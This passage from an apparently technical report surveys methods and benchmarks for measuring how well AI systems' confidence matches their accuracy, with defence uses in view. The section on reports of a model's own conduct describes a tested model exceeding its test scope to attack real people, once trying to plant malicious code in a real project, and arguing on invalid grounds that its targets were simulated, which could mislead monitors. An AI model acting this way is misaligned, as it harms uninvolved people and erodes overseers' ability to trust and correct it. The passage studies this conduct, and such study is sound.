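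The method can also meet its average guarantee while failing on every case in one group. If 90% of a classifier's pictures show desert and 10% show snow, its sets could contain the right answer for every desert picture and no snow pictures, and the 90% guarantee would still hold. No method can guarantee 90% for every individual picture without further assumptions. Engineers can get a separate guarantee for snow by running the procedure on snow pictures alone, but they then need a calibration set for each group they care about.

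Mehrtens and colleagues show this with images of seven skin conditions. The prediction sets met their overall guarantee, but they contained the right answer more often than promised for ordinary moles, the most common condition, and less often than promised for the other six, including melanoma. A doctor needs the guarantee more for melanoma than for ordinary moles, and an officer would have an equally serious problem if launchers were the rare category.

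The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same distribution as the calibration set. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on tissue images from three clinics, and its guarantee failed on images from two others. It also failed when they kept the original clinics but changed the proportion of tumours. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored the guarantee.

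*Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) reviews ways to adjust for a change without starting again. If the inputs have changed but the link between input and label has not, engineers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new conditions, provided they get the weights right. If conditions are drifting slowly, they can give more weight to recent cases and accept an approximate guarantee that weakens as the drift grows. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes violations of the same-distribution assumption as all too common and warns that ordinary conformal sets can then be misleading.

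When there are only two categories, the guarantee may be worth very little. Mehrtens and colleagues give two ways to reach 90%:

| | Right category alone | Both categories | Wrong category alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 80% of cases | 10% | 10% |
| Second system | 0% | 90% | 10% |

The first system is useful. The second outputs "launcher or not a launcher" for nine pictures out of ten, and is wrong whenever it gives a single category. An officer who took a single-category answer to be 90% certain would be seriously mistaken, because conformal prediction does not guarantee 90% accuracy for those answers in particular.

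### Token probabilities and asking the model

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a probability for every possible token, much as a classifier does for its categories. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer.

The product of an answer's token probabilities is a poor guide to whether the answer is true. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of only 36%, so long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. Engineers often average over the tokens to remove this effect, but there is little theory to justify doing so. A deeper problem is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. A model may split its probability between "the brigade left on Monday" and "it departed on Monday" even when the day is not in doubt. And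 when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has often already settled the answer, so the tokens of the final answer get high probabilities whether or not the reasoning was sound.

An AI system can estimate its own reliability from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens in its answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) finds it unclear whether any advanced method reliably outperforms a simple score based on these probabilities when the model has had no examples of the task.

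Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They called the probability it gave to "(A)" P(True). This method avoids the problem of wording in long answers, because the model chooses only between two short tokens. Without examples in the prompt, the probabilities were badly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. They improved when the prompt included 20 worked examples, and improved again on short answers when the prompt also included several other answers the model had given to the same question.

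The same researchers trained a separate output to predict, before the model answered, whether it would get a question right. They had the model answer each training question 30 times and used the share of right answers as the target. The predictions responded to evidence. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, the predicted chance of a right answer was 18%, but it rose to 78% when the researchers put a relevant encyclopedia article before the question. The predictions were often badly calibrated on new kinds of task.

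A simple method is to have the model state a probability that its answer is correct, known as verbalised confidence, which adds only a few tokens to each answer. Users can ask for a percentage or for a choice from a scale from "very low" to "very high", as in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). According to *Probability is Not Enough* (2026), a model that gives a single number can focus on the answer it already favours. Asking for probabilities across several candidate answers, adding up to 100%, makes it divide the total among them.

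A model generates a stated confidence of "80%" the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and nothing in ordinary training ties that figure to how often the model is right. *DirEAG* (2026) summarises the early research, which found that stated figures can be better calibrated than token probabilities but are still often too high. Applying the Probability Yardstick automatically is a further problem, because language models often attach much less uncertainty to a term such as "possible" than people do (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026). An analyst would do better to ask for a number and correct it against test results before converting it into a Yardstick term.

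### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

If a model invents an answer, it will often invent a different one when asked again. A user can therefore ask it the same question ten times, with some randomness in how it picks each token, and see how much the answers agree.

Simple counting runs into the problem of wording again, since ten true answers may be ten different sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. A second language model compares them in pairs. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The method then computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

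semantic entropy = −Σ (share of answers in group c) × ln(share of answers in group c)

Suppose an analyst asks an AI system ten times which base a brigade left. If all ten answers name the northern base, the entropy is zero. If seven name the northern base, two the eastern and one the southern, it is 0.80. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. These numbers are not probabilities, so someone still has to test the system on questions with known answers to find out how often answers with an entropy of 0.80 are right.

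Farquhar and colleagues also handled longer texts, which are closer to what an intelligence analyst would need. They had a model write biographies, split them into factual claims, and generated questions that each claim would answer. The model then answered each question three more times. This gives every claim its own score, though one paragraph may require dozens of additional queries.

In tests on several models of the time, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones better than P(True), with an average AUROC of 0.79 against 0.70. Semantic entropy relies on grouping answers by meaning, and it can go wrong when the grouping is too fine. In one case it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as conflicting answers to a question about when a television service began.

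A more serious limit is that asking a model the same question repeatedly only exposes errors that vary between answers. If the training data contained a common misconception, the model may repeat it ten times out of ten. The same would happen if an enemy had planted a false message among the intercepts that the model was summarising. All ten summaries would include the false message, and the analyst would see an entropy of zero, the score that indicates the highest reliability.

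### Probes that read internal activations

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these as its input and predicts whether the answer will be right. To build one, engineers run the model on questions with known answers, save the activations, and record which answers were right. They then fit weights w and a constant b in a formula such as

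probability of being right = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

where h is the list of activations at one point in the text. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simple probes like this worked better than more complicated ones. Fitting a probe needs labelled questions, but using it costs almost nothing, because the model produces the activations in any case.

Probes can pick up information that the model's stated confidence leaves out. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe was better calibrated than the percentages the same model wrote down, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Another 2026 paper, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found that before the model began its written reasoning, a probe could partly predict whether its forecast would come true. Two types of probe separated good forecasts from bad ones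 equally well, but one was persistently overconfident.

It is less clear what a probe measures. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that a probe can score well just by detecting length or difficulty, because long answers and answers to hard questions are wrong more often. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in the model's reasoning. After accounting for question difficulty, it found that the activations added little when comparing different questions but still helped to separate right from wrong answers to the same question. A measure of difficulty is still useful for deciding what an analyst should check, but a probe that relies on it may fail on a new kind of question whose difficulty shows up differently. Farquhar and colleagues found that their version of a probe got worse on questions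 that differed from its training questions.

### Training a model to state honest probabilities

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a justified answer, and "I don't know" earns as little as a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the reward so that the model's stated confidence counts as well. The model writes an answer and a probability s, and receives

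reward = c − (s − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score for that one answer.

To see why this favours honest figures, suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows the average penalty for different stated probabilities, using the squared distance between s and c and, for comparison, the plain distance.

| Stated probability | Average squared penalty | Average plain penalty |
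|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 × 0.49 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

The squared penalty is smallest on average when the model outputs 60%, the true probability. Without squaring, the average penalty would be smallest at 100%. A scoring rule is called "proper" if the true probability gets the best average score, and the Brier score is one of several such rules.

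Damani and colleagues prove that their reward, which includes such a rule, does not encourage a model to give answers that are certain to be wrong and mark them 0%, even though doing so would make it perfectly calibrated. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly states that probability, it earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so the model does best to give the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average, compared with zero for a deliberately wrong one.

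The logarithmic score is also a proper rule, but it lacks this property because its penalty has no upper limit. If the developers used it in place of the Brier score, the honest 60% answer would earn 0.6 − 0.67, or −0.07, and the model would earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose.

Damani and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 20,000 questions. On questions of the same type, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.03, compared with 0.37 under the usual reward, and its accuracy was almost the same. On six other sets of questions, its ECE was 0.21, which is less than half the error under the usual reward but still too large for many decisions.

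Several 2026 methods build on this. *RL-ARC* (2026) also adds a Brier penalty to the reward for being right, while *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards the model for matching a calibrated measure of how much its repeated answers vary. This kind of training can reward only figures that the model produces, so a model that nearly always writes "95%" seldom gets the chance to learn when 60% would be better. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes first training the model on examples with a wider range of figures. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* instead trains the model to write down the probability that a probe reads from its activations.

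All this training depends on questions with known answers, which are easy to find for trivia and mathematics but much scarcer for a foreign leader's intentions, since those may stay unknown for years. Forecasts with a fixed date could supply some of the missing questions.

### Which methods work with a closed model on a classified network?

The table compares what each method requires. "Closed" means that the supplier gives users the model's outputs but not its weights, which are the numbers learned during training.

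| Method | Access it needs | Labelled cases | Extra computation per answer | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with temperature scaling | Probability of every category | A moderate set | Almost none | Yes, if the supplier shows the probabilities |
| Ensemble | Control of training | None beyond the training data | One run per additional network | Only if the supplier builds it |
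| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Activations, or just the top probability | Some, to set the cut-off | Little | Only the simplest version |
| Conformal prediction | A score for every category | About 1,000 | Almost none | Yes, if the supplier shows the scores |
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Needed for calibration | None | Only if the supplier shows them |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | A few worked examples | One short query | Only if the supplier shows them |
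| Verbalised confidence | Text | Needed for calibration | A few tokens | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | Text, plus a second model | Needed for calibration | About ten answers and many comparisons | Yes |
| Probe | Activations | Needed to fit it | Almost none | Only if the supplier builds it |
| Training with a scoring rule | Weights | Thousands | A few tokens | Only if the supplier does it |

An agency that can only send text to a commercial language model and read its replies must therefore rely mainly on verbalised confidence and repeated answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that these are the common choices for closed models. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists a few other methods that need only text, such as having several models check one another, but they also need more queries. Verbalised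 confidence is easy to collect, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, obtained it from 15 leading models through prompts alone.

Repeating a short question ten times takes seconds, but when an AI agent carries out a long series of steps, such as searching databases and drafting a report, each repetition may mean running the whole series again. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that checking whether repeated answers agree takes more resources than producing the answer, and judges it impractical where speed matters. A sensible compromise would be to collect the system's stated confidence in every claim and use repetition only for those a decision depends on.

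If the AI system runs on a classified network, the second model that groups answers by meaning has to run there too, since the answers may be secret. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used a commercial model for this, but they also tried a specialised one with 1.5 billion parameters, small enough for an agency to run on its own machines. The labelled questions may also be secret, in which case the agency's own staff, or cleared staff from the supplier, have to do the calibration.

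An agency can correct a model's stated confidence without access to the model's weights. The agency collects the model's confidence figures on several hundred questions with known answers, then fits a curve that maps each figure to how often the model was right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* did this with isotonic regression, which fits a series of rising steps, and improved both verbalised confidence and P(True), the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. The study also found that stated confidence worked very well for one model and hardly better than chance for another, so an agency can't assume that a method that suited one model will suit its own. The agency has to fit the curve again when the supplier replaces the model.

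The table's "only if" entries are negotiable. A supplier would need little effort to provide a probe or a list of token probabilities, and a defence ministry is a large enough customer to ask for either in the contract.

### What each method can tell a decision-maker

The first of the seven things a decision-maker needs is the likelihood that the particular judgement is correct. Temperature scaling, probes and stated confidence estimate this directly, while semantic entropy must first be converted into a probability. Conformal prediction is less specific, because it gives a list of possible answers that includes the correct one at a guaranteed average rate. For a report written by a language model, only methods that score each claim separately are much use for this purpose.

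Few methods assess how sound the basis for a judgement is. A softmax score or a stated percentage, like the convoy analysts' 60%, does not show how much evidence is behind it. Disagreement within an ensemble comes closest to showing this, because the networks tend to differ most where the training data were thin. Kadavath's trained output also changed when the model received a relevant source, but it was still a single probability, so the reader could not tell a well-sourced 60% from a poorly sourced one. No method in the table assesses whether a source is honest or up to date, which is a large part of what an analyst means by "moderate confidence".

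Out-of-distribution detectors can indicate whether a case lies within tested conditions, if the designer anticipated the right kind of change. The rates for each type of error mostly have to come from external tests. Conformal prediction is a partial exception, because engineers can calibrate it separately for each category. They could then guarantee that 95% of real launchers get a set of possible labels that includes "launcher". This would limit the share of launchers the system misses, but not the number of false alarms.

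Outputs that name the alternatives are the most helpful for identifying the causes of doubt. An officer who sees the conformal set "launcher or lorry" knows what another drone pass should look for. An analyst who sees the groups of answers behind a semantic entropy score might learn that the model named the northern base seven times and the eastern base twice, and can go back to the intercepts about those two. An interface that shows only the entropy score leaves out this more useful information.

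A language model can also explain its doubts in words, which may resemble the statement that British analysts attach to a confidence rating. Damani and colleagues' model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a numerical confidence estimate. But the reward depends only on the answer and the estimate, so the training does not directly check whether the analysis is true. An analyst could use it as a list of things to look into, but would have no grounds to give it in a report as the reason for the doubt.

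## How well do current models' reports match their actual performance?

Most language models state more confidence than their results justify. The best models of late 2026 are much better than their predecessors at declining factual questions they would get wrong. The evidence on longer tasks, such as fixing a fault in a large program, is less encouraging. Nearly all the evidence on both kinds of task comes from tests of general knowledge and programming rather than defence work.

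### Confidence in expert answers

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions with short answers, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each model gives an answer and a confidence level for it, and another model marks the answer against a key. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard listed 55 models in November 2026, with a calibration error for all but two.

Testers calculate this root-mean-square error by squaring the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Large gaps therefore count for more than they do in expected calibration error (ECE). A model's average confidence cannot exceed its accuracy by more than this error, so its accuracy plus the error is the highest average confidence it can have stated.

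| Place by accuracy | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
| 2nd | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| 3rd | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |
| 20th | 20.3% | 34 | 54% |
| 55th | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |

When the exam first came out, every model had a calibration error above 80 and an accuracy below 10%. The leading model's error is now 39, but the whole improvement could come from better answers rather than better self-assessment. A model that always reported 94% confidence would have had an error of 91 when it got 3% of the questions right, and would have an error of 39 now that it gets 55% right. The second model must have been more cautious, since its average confidence was at most 67%. The model in 20th place is better calibrated than all but one of the more accurate models with a published error, so an agency that buys the most accurate model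 may not get the best calibrated one.

The leaderboard does not report discrimination, which is whether a model gives higher figures to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model with an error of 39 could still do this, in which case an agency could use test results to correct the figures.

The exam probably makes models look somewhat worse than they are. Its organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time got wrong, which favours questions those models answered wrongly but with confidence. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong. An encyclopedia article with the same title, *Humanity's Last Exam*, cites a 2025 investigation suggesting that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. A model that confidently gave the right answer to one of those questions would be scored as overconfident. The article also gives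 Scale's February 2026 error figures for some well-known models: 50 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 49 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and 46 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Flawed keys are unlikely to explain errors that large.

Many judgements have no answer key. Developers describe some of these in system cards, the reports they publish on the testing of new models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's November 2026 card on an exercise in which expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 for biological research. The card describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimated how new a small variation on existing work was. This finding is qualitative, but the model again erred towards overstatement.

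### Declining to answer

A model can also express doubt by refusing to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, tested this with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. They instructed each model to answer only if it was confident, and gave it no documents or search tools. The score is

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) / all questions

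A right answer adds one point and a wrong answer subtracts one, so an answer with probability p of being right adds 2p − 1 points on average. A refusal adds nothing, so a model should answer when p is above 50% and refuse when it is below. The test therefore checks only whether a model can tell which side of 50% its chance of being right falls on, and a model can do well without being able to tell a 60% chance from a 90% chance.

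In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8, and a program that refused every question would have come fourth. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A year after the first results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 54, Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. The improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest, because the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it than on the old version. There is little sign that developers trained their models on the published questions, since scores on the public and private questions differ by only 0.2 points on average.

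The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were wrong, partly right or refusals. The rate can be misleading because it doesn't measure how many of the answers a model gives are right, which is what a reader wants to know. That number can be calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or refused | Hallucination rate | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
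|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku, 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 93% |

(The figures are rounded, and the two years used different sets of questions.)

Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate than GPT-5, but the answers it gave were slightly less likely to be right. It had less knowledge, so although it declined to answer most of the questions, it still gave more wrong answers than right ones.

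Gemini 4 Carbon's result is good evidence of discrimination. If it had refused questions at random, its 93% accuracy on the questions it answered would also be its accuracy on the full set, but the most accurate model in the test reached only 68%. It must have refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong.

Of the two 2026 models, Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more questions right in every 100, but also about 17 more wrong. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 54% as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a brainstorming session, but it seems very unlikely in a targeting cell.

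Artificial Analysis reports that the lowest hallucination rate of any model fell from 17% in April 2026 to 4% in November. All these results concern facts that models recall from training. A model that summarises fifty intercepts for an analyst can make other kinds of mistake, such as attributing a detail to the wrong source.

### Other questions to ask a model

Other self-ratings may be more informative than confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.0 Flash, complete 38 kinds of task in eight fields. After each task, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10 and also rated six other things, including the effort the task had taken and its own ability to do it.

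Models' confidence ratings were seldom the best at separating their right answers from their wrong ones. The best rating for each model had an AUROC 7 to 10 percentage points higher than confidence on average, on a scale where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100. Effort was most often the best rating. It was more useful on reasoning tasks, while ability and confidence did better on recall tasks. Effort was also better calibrated than confidence because it implied less optimistic success rates, in both small and large models.

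Some of the gain in discrimination is luck, because choosing the best of seven ratings after seeing the results favours ratings that did well by chance. But luck alone would have spread the wins more evenly among the seven, and some ratings, such as how pleasant the task was, were almost useless.

An agency using a closed model could easily ask it for an effort rating. The rating is not a probability, so the agency would need test cases to find out how often answers with an effort rating of 3 or 8 are right. Combining all seven ratings can help further, although a simple average did worse than confidence alone. The best method of learning weights from examples raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, depending on the type of model and task difficulty.

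### Predicting success on a whole task

A supervisor who gives an AI agent a long task wants to know at the start whether the agent is likely to succeed, and at the end whether it has. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on these questions.

In one experiment, models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and attempted the tasks separately. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved. Most discriminated better than chance, giving somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at this, except for Anthropic's, which improved in both calibration and discrimination with each successive model.

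In the second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in turn and could accept or decline each one. Success on an accepted contract earned a dollar and failure cost a dollar. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted everything would therefore break even, while one that perfectly predicted its successes would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. Over 512 trials, GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of them by the fifth contract, and its profit rose.

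Sonnet 3.5 had become more selective about which contracts it accepted, but no better at distinguishing the tasks it would complete from those it would fail. Being more selective let it use the ability it already had, because a model that accepts every contract gains nothing from its estimates, however well they rank the tasks. All the models made roughly rational decisions given the probabilities they stated, so their bad decisions came from inaccurate probabilities. Even after repeated failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time.

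In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 longer programming problems and gave a new estimate after every step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models had clearly better discrimination at the end than at the beginning. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

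Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested later models on harder problems. Agents attempted 100 tasks that required changes to several files of real software. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success either before the work began or after seeing the finished changes.

| Model | Actual success | Average prediction after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
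|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were badly calibrated and not much better than chance at telling successes from failures. They seemed to do slightly worse at this after seeing the work, although they then had more information. With 100 tasks the margins of error are wide, and none of these differences is statistically significant by itself. A plausible explanation is that tidy work raises the models' confidence even when it is wrong. In one case the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because of a technical detail it could not look up. It raised this to 82% after seeing a solution that looked sensible, but the solution failed.

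Across all the models and methods, 62% of predictions for failed tasks gave a 70% or higher chance of success, while only 11% of predictions for successful tasks gave a chance below 30%. A supervisor who relied on these predictions would often accept bad work, though they would rarely reject work that was good.

A drop in confidence partway through a task was not a useful warning of failure either. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but the drop was larger on tasks that succeeded (46 percentage points) than on tasks that failed (38). This seems to conflict with Barkan and colleagues' finding that Claude models grew more confident as they worked. One difference is that Barkan's agents judged their own progress, while in the later study a separate agent judged an unfinished record, which may make the work look worse than it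 is.

The British officials in the CETaS exercise wanted corroboration for AI outputs, and the easiest way to get it is to ask a second model. Here, that would have done harm by lending support to predictions that were mostly wrong. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. The models came from three different companies but had the same bias, so their agreement did not make a prediction more credible.

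Similar results appear outside programming tests of this kind. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of getting confidence figures from agents on five benchmarks. GPT-5.1 overestimated its success with every method on every benchmark, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.24 and 0.66.

The same paper shows that a common way to score a whole task, multiplying together the agent's stated confidence at each step, can mislead testers. When the researchers replaced the stated confidences with random numbers, the products could still pick out failed runs on several benchmarks, apparently because longer runs get smaller products and fail more often. A tester who saw only that the scores picked out failed runs might credit the agent with self-knowledge, when counting its steps would have identified them too.

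Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the success rates are out of date. The overconfidence may also have shrunk, as it has for factual questions, but greater capability alone did not reliably reduce it in the models Barkan and colleagues compared.

### Reports on a model's own conduct

A supervisor may also need to know whether an agent has followed its instructions, or whether its next step would cause harm. If nobody watched the work, the agent's report may be the only one available.

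In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, with internet access allowed and the model's usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

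AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would be harmful. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

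The model agreed that an attack would be harmful in one continuation of a situation and carried out the attack in a separate continuation of the same situation. The newspaper describes these as consecutive steps. The model's answer in one continuation did not reliably predict its action in the other, but it could still have been useful. A supervisor who asked the question before each step and stopped the agent whenever it answered yes would have prevented many of the attacks, though it would have been wrong to take a yes as a sign that the agent would hold back.

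The model's reasoning during the attacks was less accurate than its answers to direct questions. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. The Indian Express reports that it never wrongly concluded that they were real. If the model had been honestly confused, it would have made some errors in each direction, but all of these errors favoured continuing the task. AISI describes this as motivated reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that it could also weaken oversight, because people who monitor an agent by reading its reasoning would find an innocent explanation there.

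In Barkan's contract experiment, by contrast, the models' stated probabilities predicted their decisions well. How well self-reports predict behaviour can therefore vary by setting, and calibration on factual questions is not evidence that a model will report its own conduct accurately.

### Why are models overconfident?

The best-known explanation for why models guess instead of admitting uncertainty is the way developers grade them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares a model to a student taking an exam that does not penalise wrong answers. Most benchmarks, like the usual training reward, give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, so the models learn to guess.

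Kalai and colleagues want the organisers of the main benchmarks to change their scoring, and doubt that additional hallucination tests will do much while those benchmarks dominate the rankings. Early results from AA-Omniscience, one such additional test, fit their account: GPT-5 guessed at most of the questions it could not answer, even though it had been told that a refusal was better than a mistake. Scores later rose steeply in a year when the test was available. Such tests may therefore influence developers, but the developers could have changed their training for other reasons.

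This account explains why a model answers when it should refuse, but it does not fully explain why the model writes "95%" beside a guess instead of "10%". Ordinary grading ignores the stated figure, so it does not directly reward or punish overconfidence.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) proposes some causes that could fill this gap. They arise after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. If people prefer answers that sound sure, the model learns to sound sure whether or not it is right. The problem may be worse when another language model does the rating. Further training can also make the model's token probabilities more extreme.

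However, Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that training on human ratings can make one form of self-report, stated confidence, better calibrated and more informative.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also argues that models have no mechanism for telling gaps in their own knowledge from ambiguity in the question. This claim seems too strong. Kadavath's model raised its estimate of success sharply when it received a relevant article, so it must have had some information about what it was missing. The agent experiments are also evidence against the claim, because most models gave slightly higher estimates for the tasks they could do, even though nearly all the estimates were too high. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the stated estimates without destroying the information behind them, but other causes could too.

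### What reduces overconfidence?

Researchers have tried several remedies, and most of them do more for calibration than for discrimination.

| Remedy | Effect on calibration | Effect on discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Letting the model see its past successes and failures (Barkan and colleagues) | Some models became less overconfident, but none fully corrected it | Slight gains for most models, losses for several small ones |
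| Asking the reviewing agent to look for faults (Kaddour and colleagues) | ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5 | AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Correcting the figures afterwards with a fitted curve (Kaddour and colleagues) | ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01 for GPT-5.2-Codex | None, because the order of the tasks stays the same |
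| Asking about effort as well as confidence (Bhattacharyya and colleagues) | Effort gave less optimistic estimates | AUROC usually rose |

The fitted curve gives by far the best calibration in the table, but even well-calibrated predictions can be of little use. GPT-5.2-Codex's predictions hardly separated success from failure, so after the correction most of them must lie close to 35%, its average success rate. The result resembles System A, which attached 70% to every label. A supervisor would learn that about a third of the work was good, but very little about whether any particular piece was.

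Asking reviewers to look for faults is more promising because it can produce new information. In one task, a reviewer with the ordinary instruction gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of working, but the change failed. A reviewer told to look for problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the relevant field, and gave the change a 25% chance. For Claude and Gemini, the search for faults lowered confidence more on failed tasks than on successful ones, though with 100 tasks this could still be chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence on both by about the same amount, which the fitted curve does better and more cheaply. The search also raised the cost of each review from $0.23 to $0.52.

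Looking for faults also helped with corroboration. When all three models did so, they agreed on only 44% of the tasks, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. This is still a poor record, but a supervisor can at least use disagreement as a sign that a person should check the work.

Training can change the confidence figures a model produces. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty to the training reward, which more than halved the calibration error even on new kinds of question. But the error on those questions was still about 21 percentage points, seven times the error of about three points on familiar questions. A buyer who saw only the result for familiar questions would therefore expect much better calibration than the model has on new ones. The gain might carry over better or worse in a larger model.

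A supplier that advertises a calibrated model should state which questions it tested the model on and report a measure of discrimination alongside the calibration error. The easiest safeguard for an agency is to hold back some test questions of a type the supplier has never seen.

Self-reporting can also slightly reduce a model's performance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the average success rate across five models and five benchmarks was 28.6% with the simplest method of reporting uncertainty and 27.0% with the most elaborate. A loss of 1.6 points would be acceptable if the reports showed which results to check, but GPT-5.1 was still overconfident on every benchmark with the most elaborate method.

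## Do the reports stay accurate in military and intelligence use?

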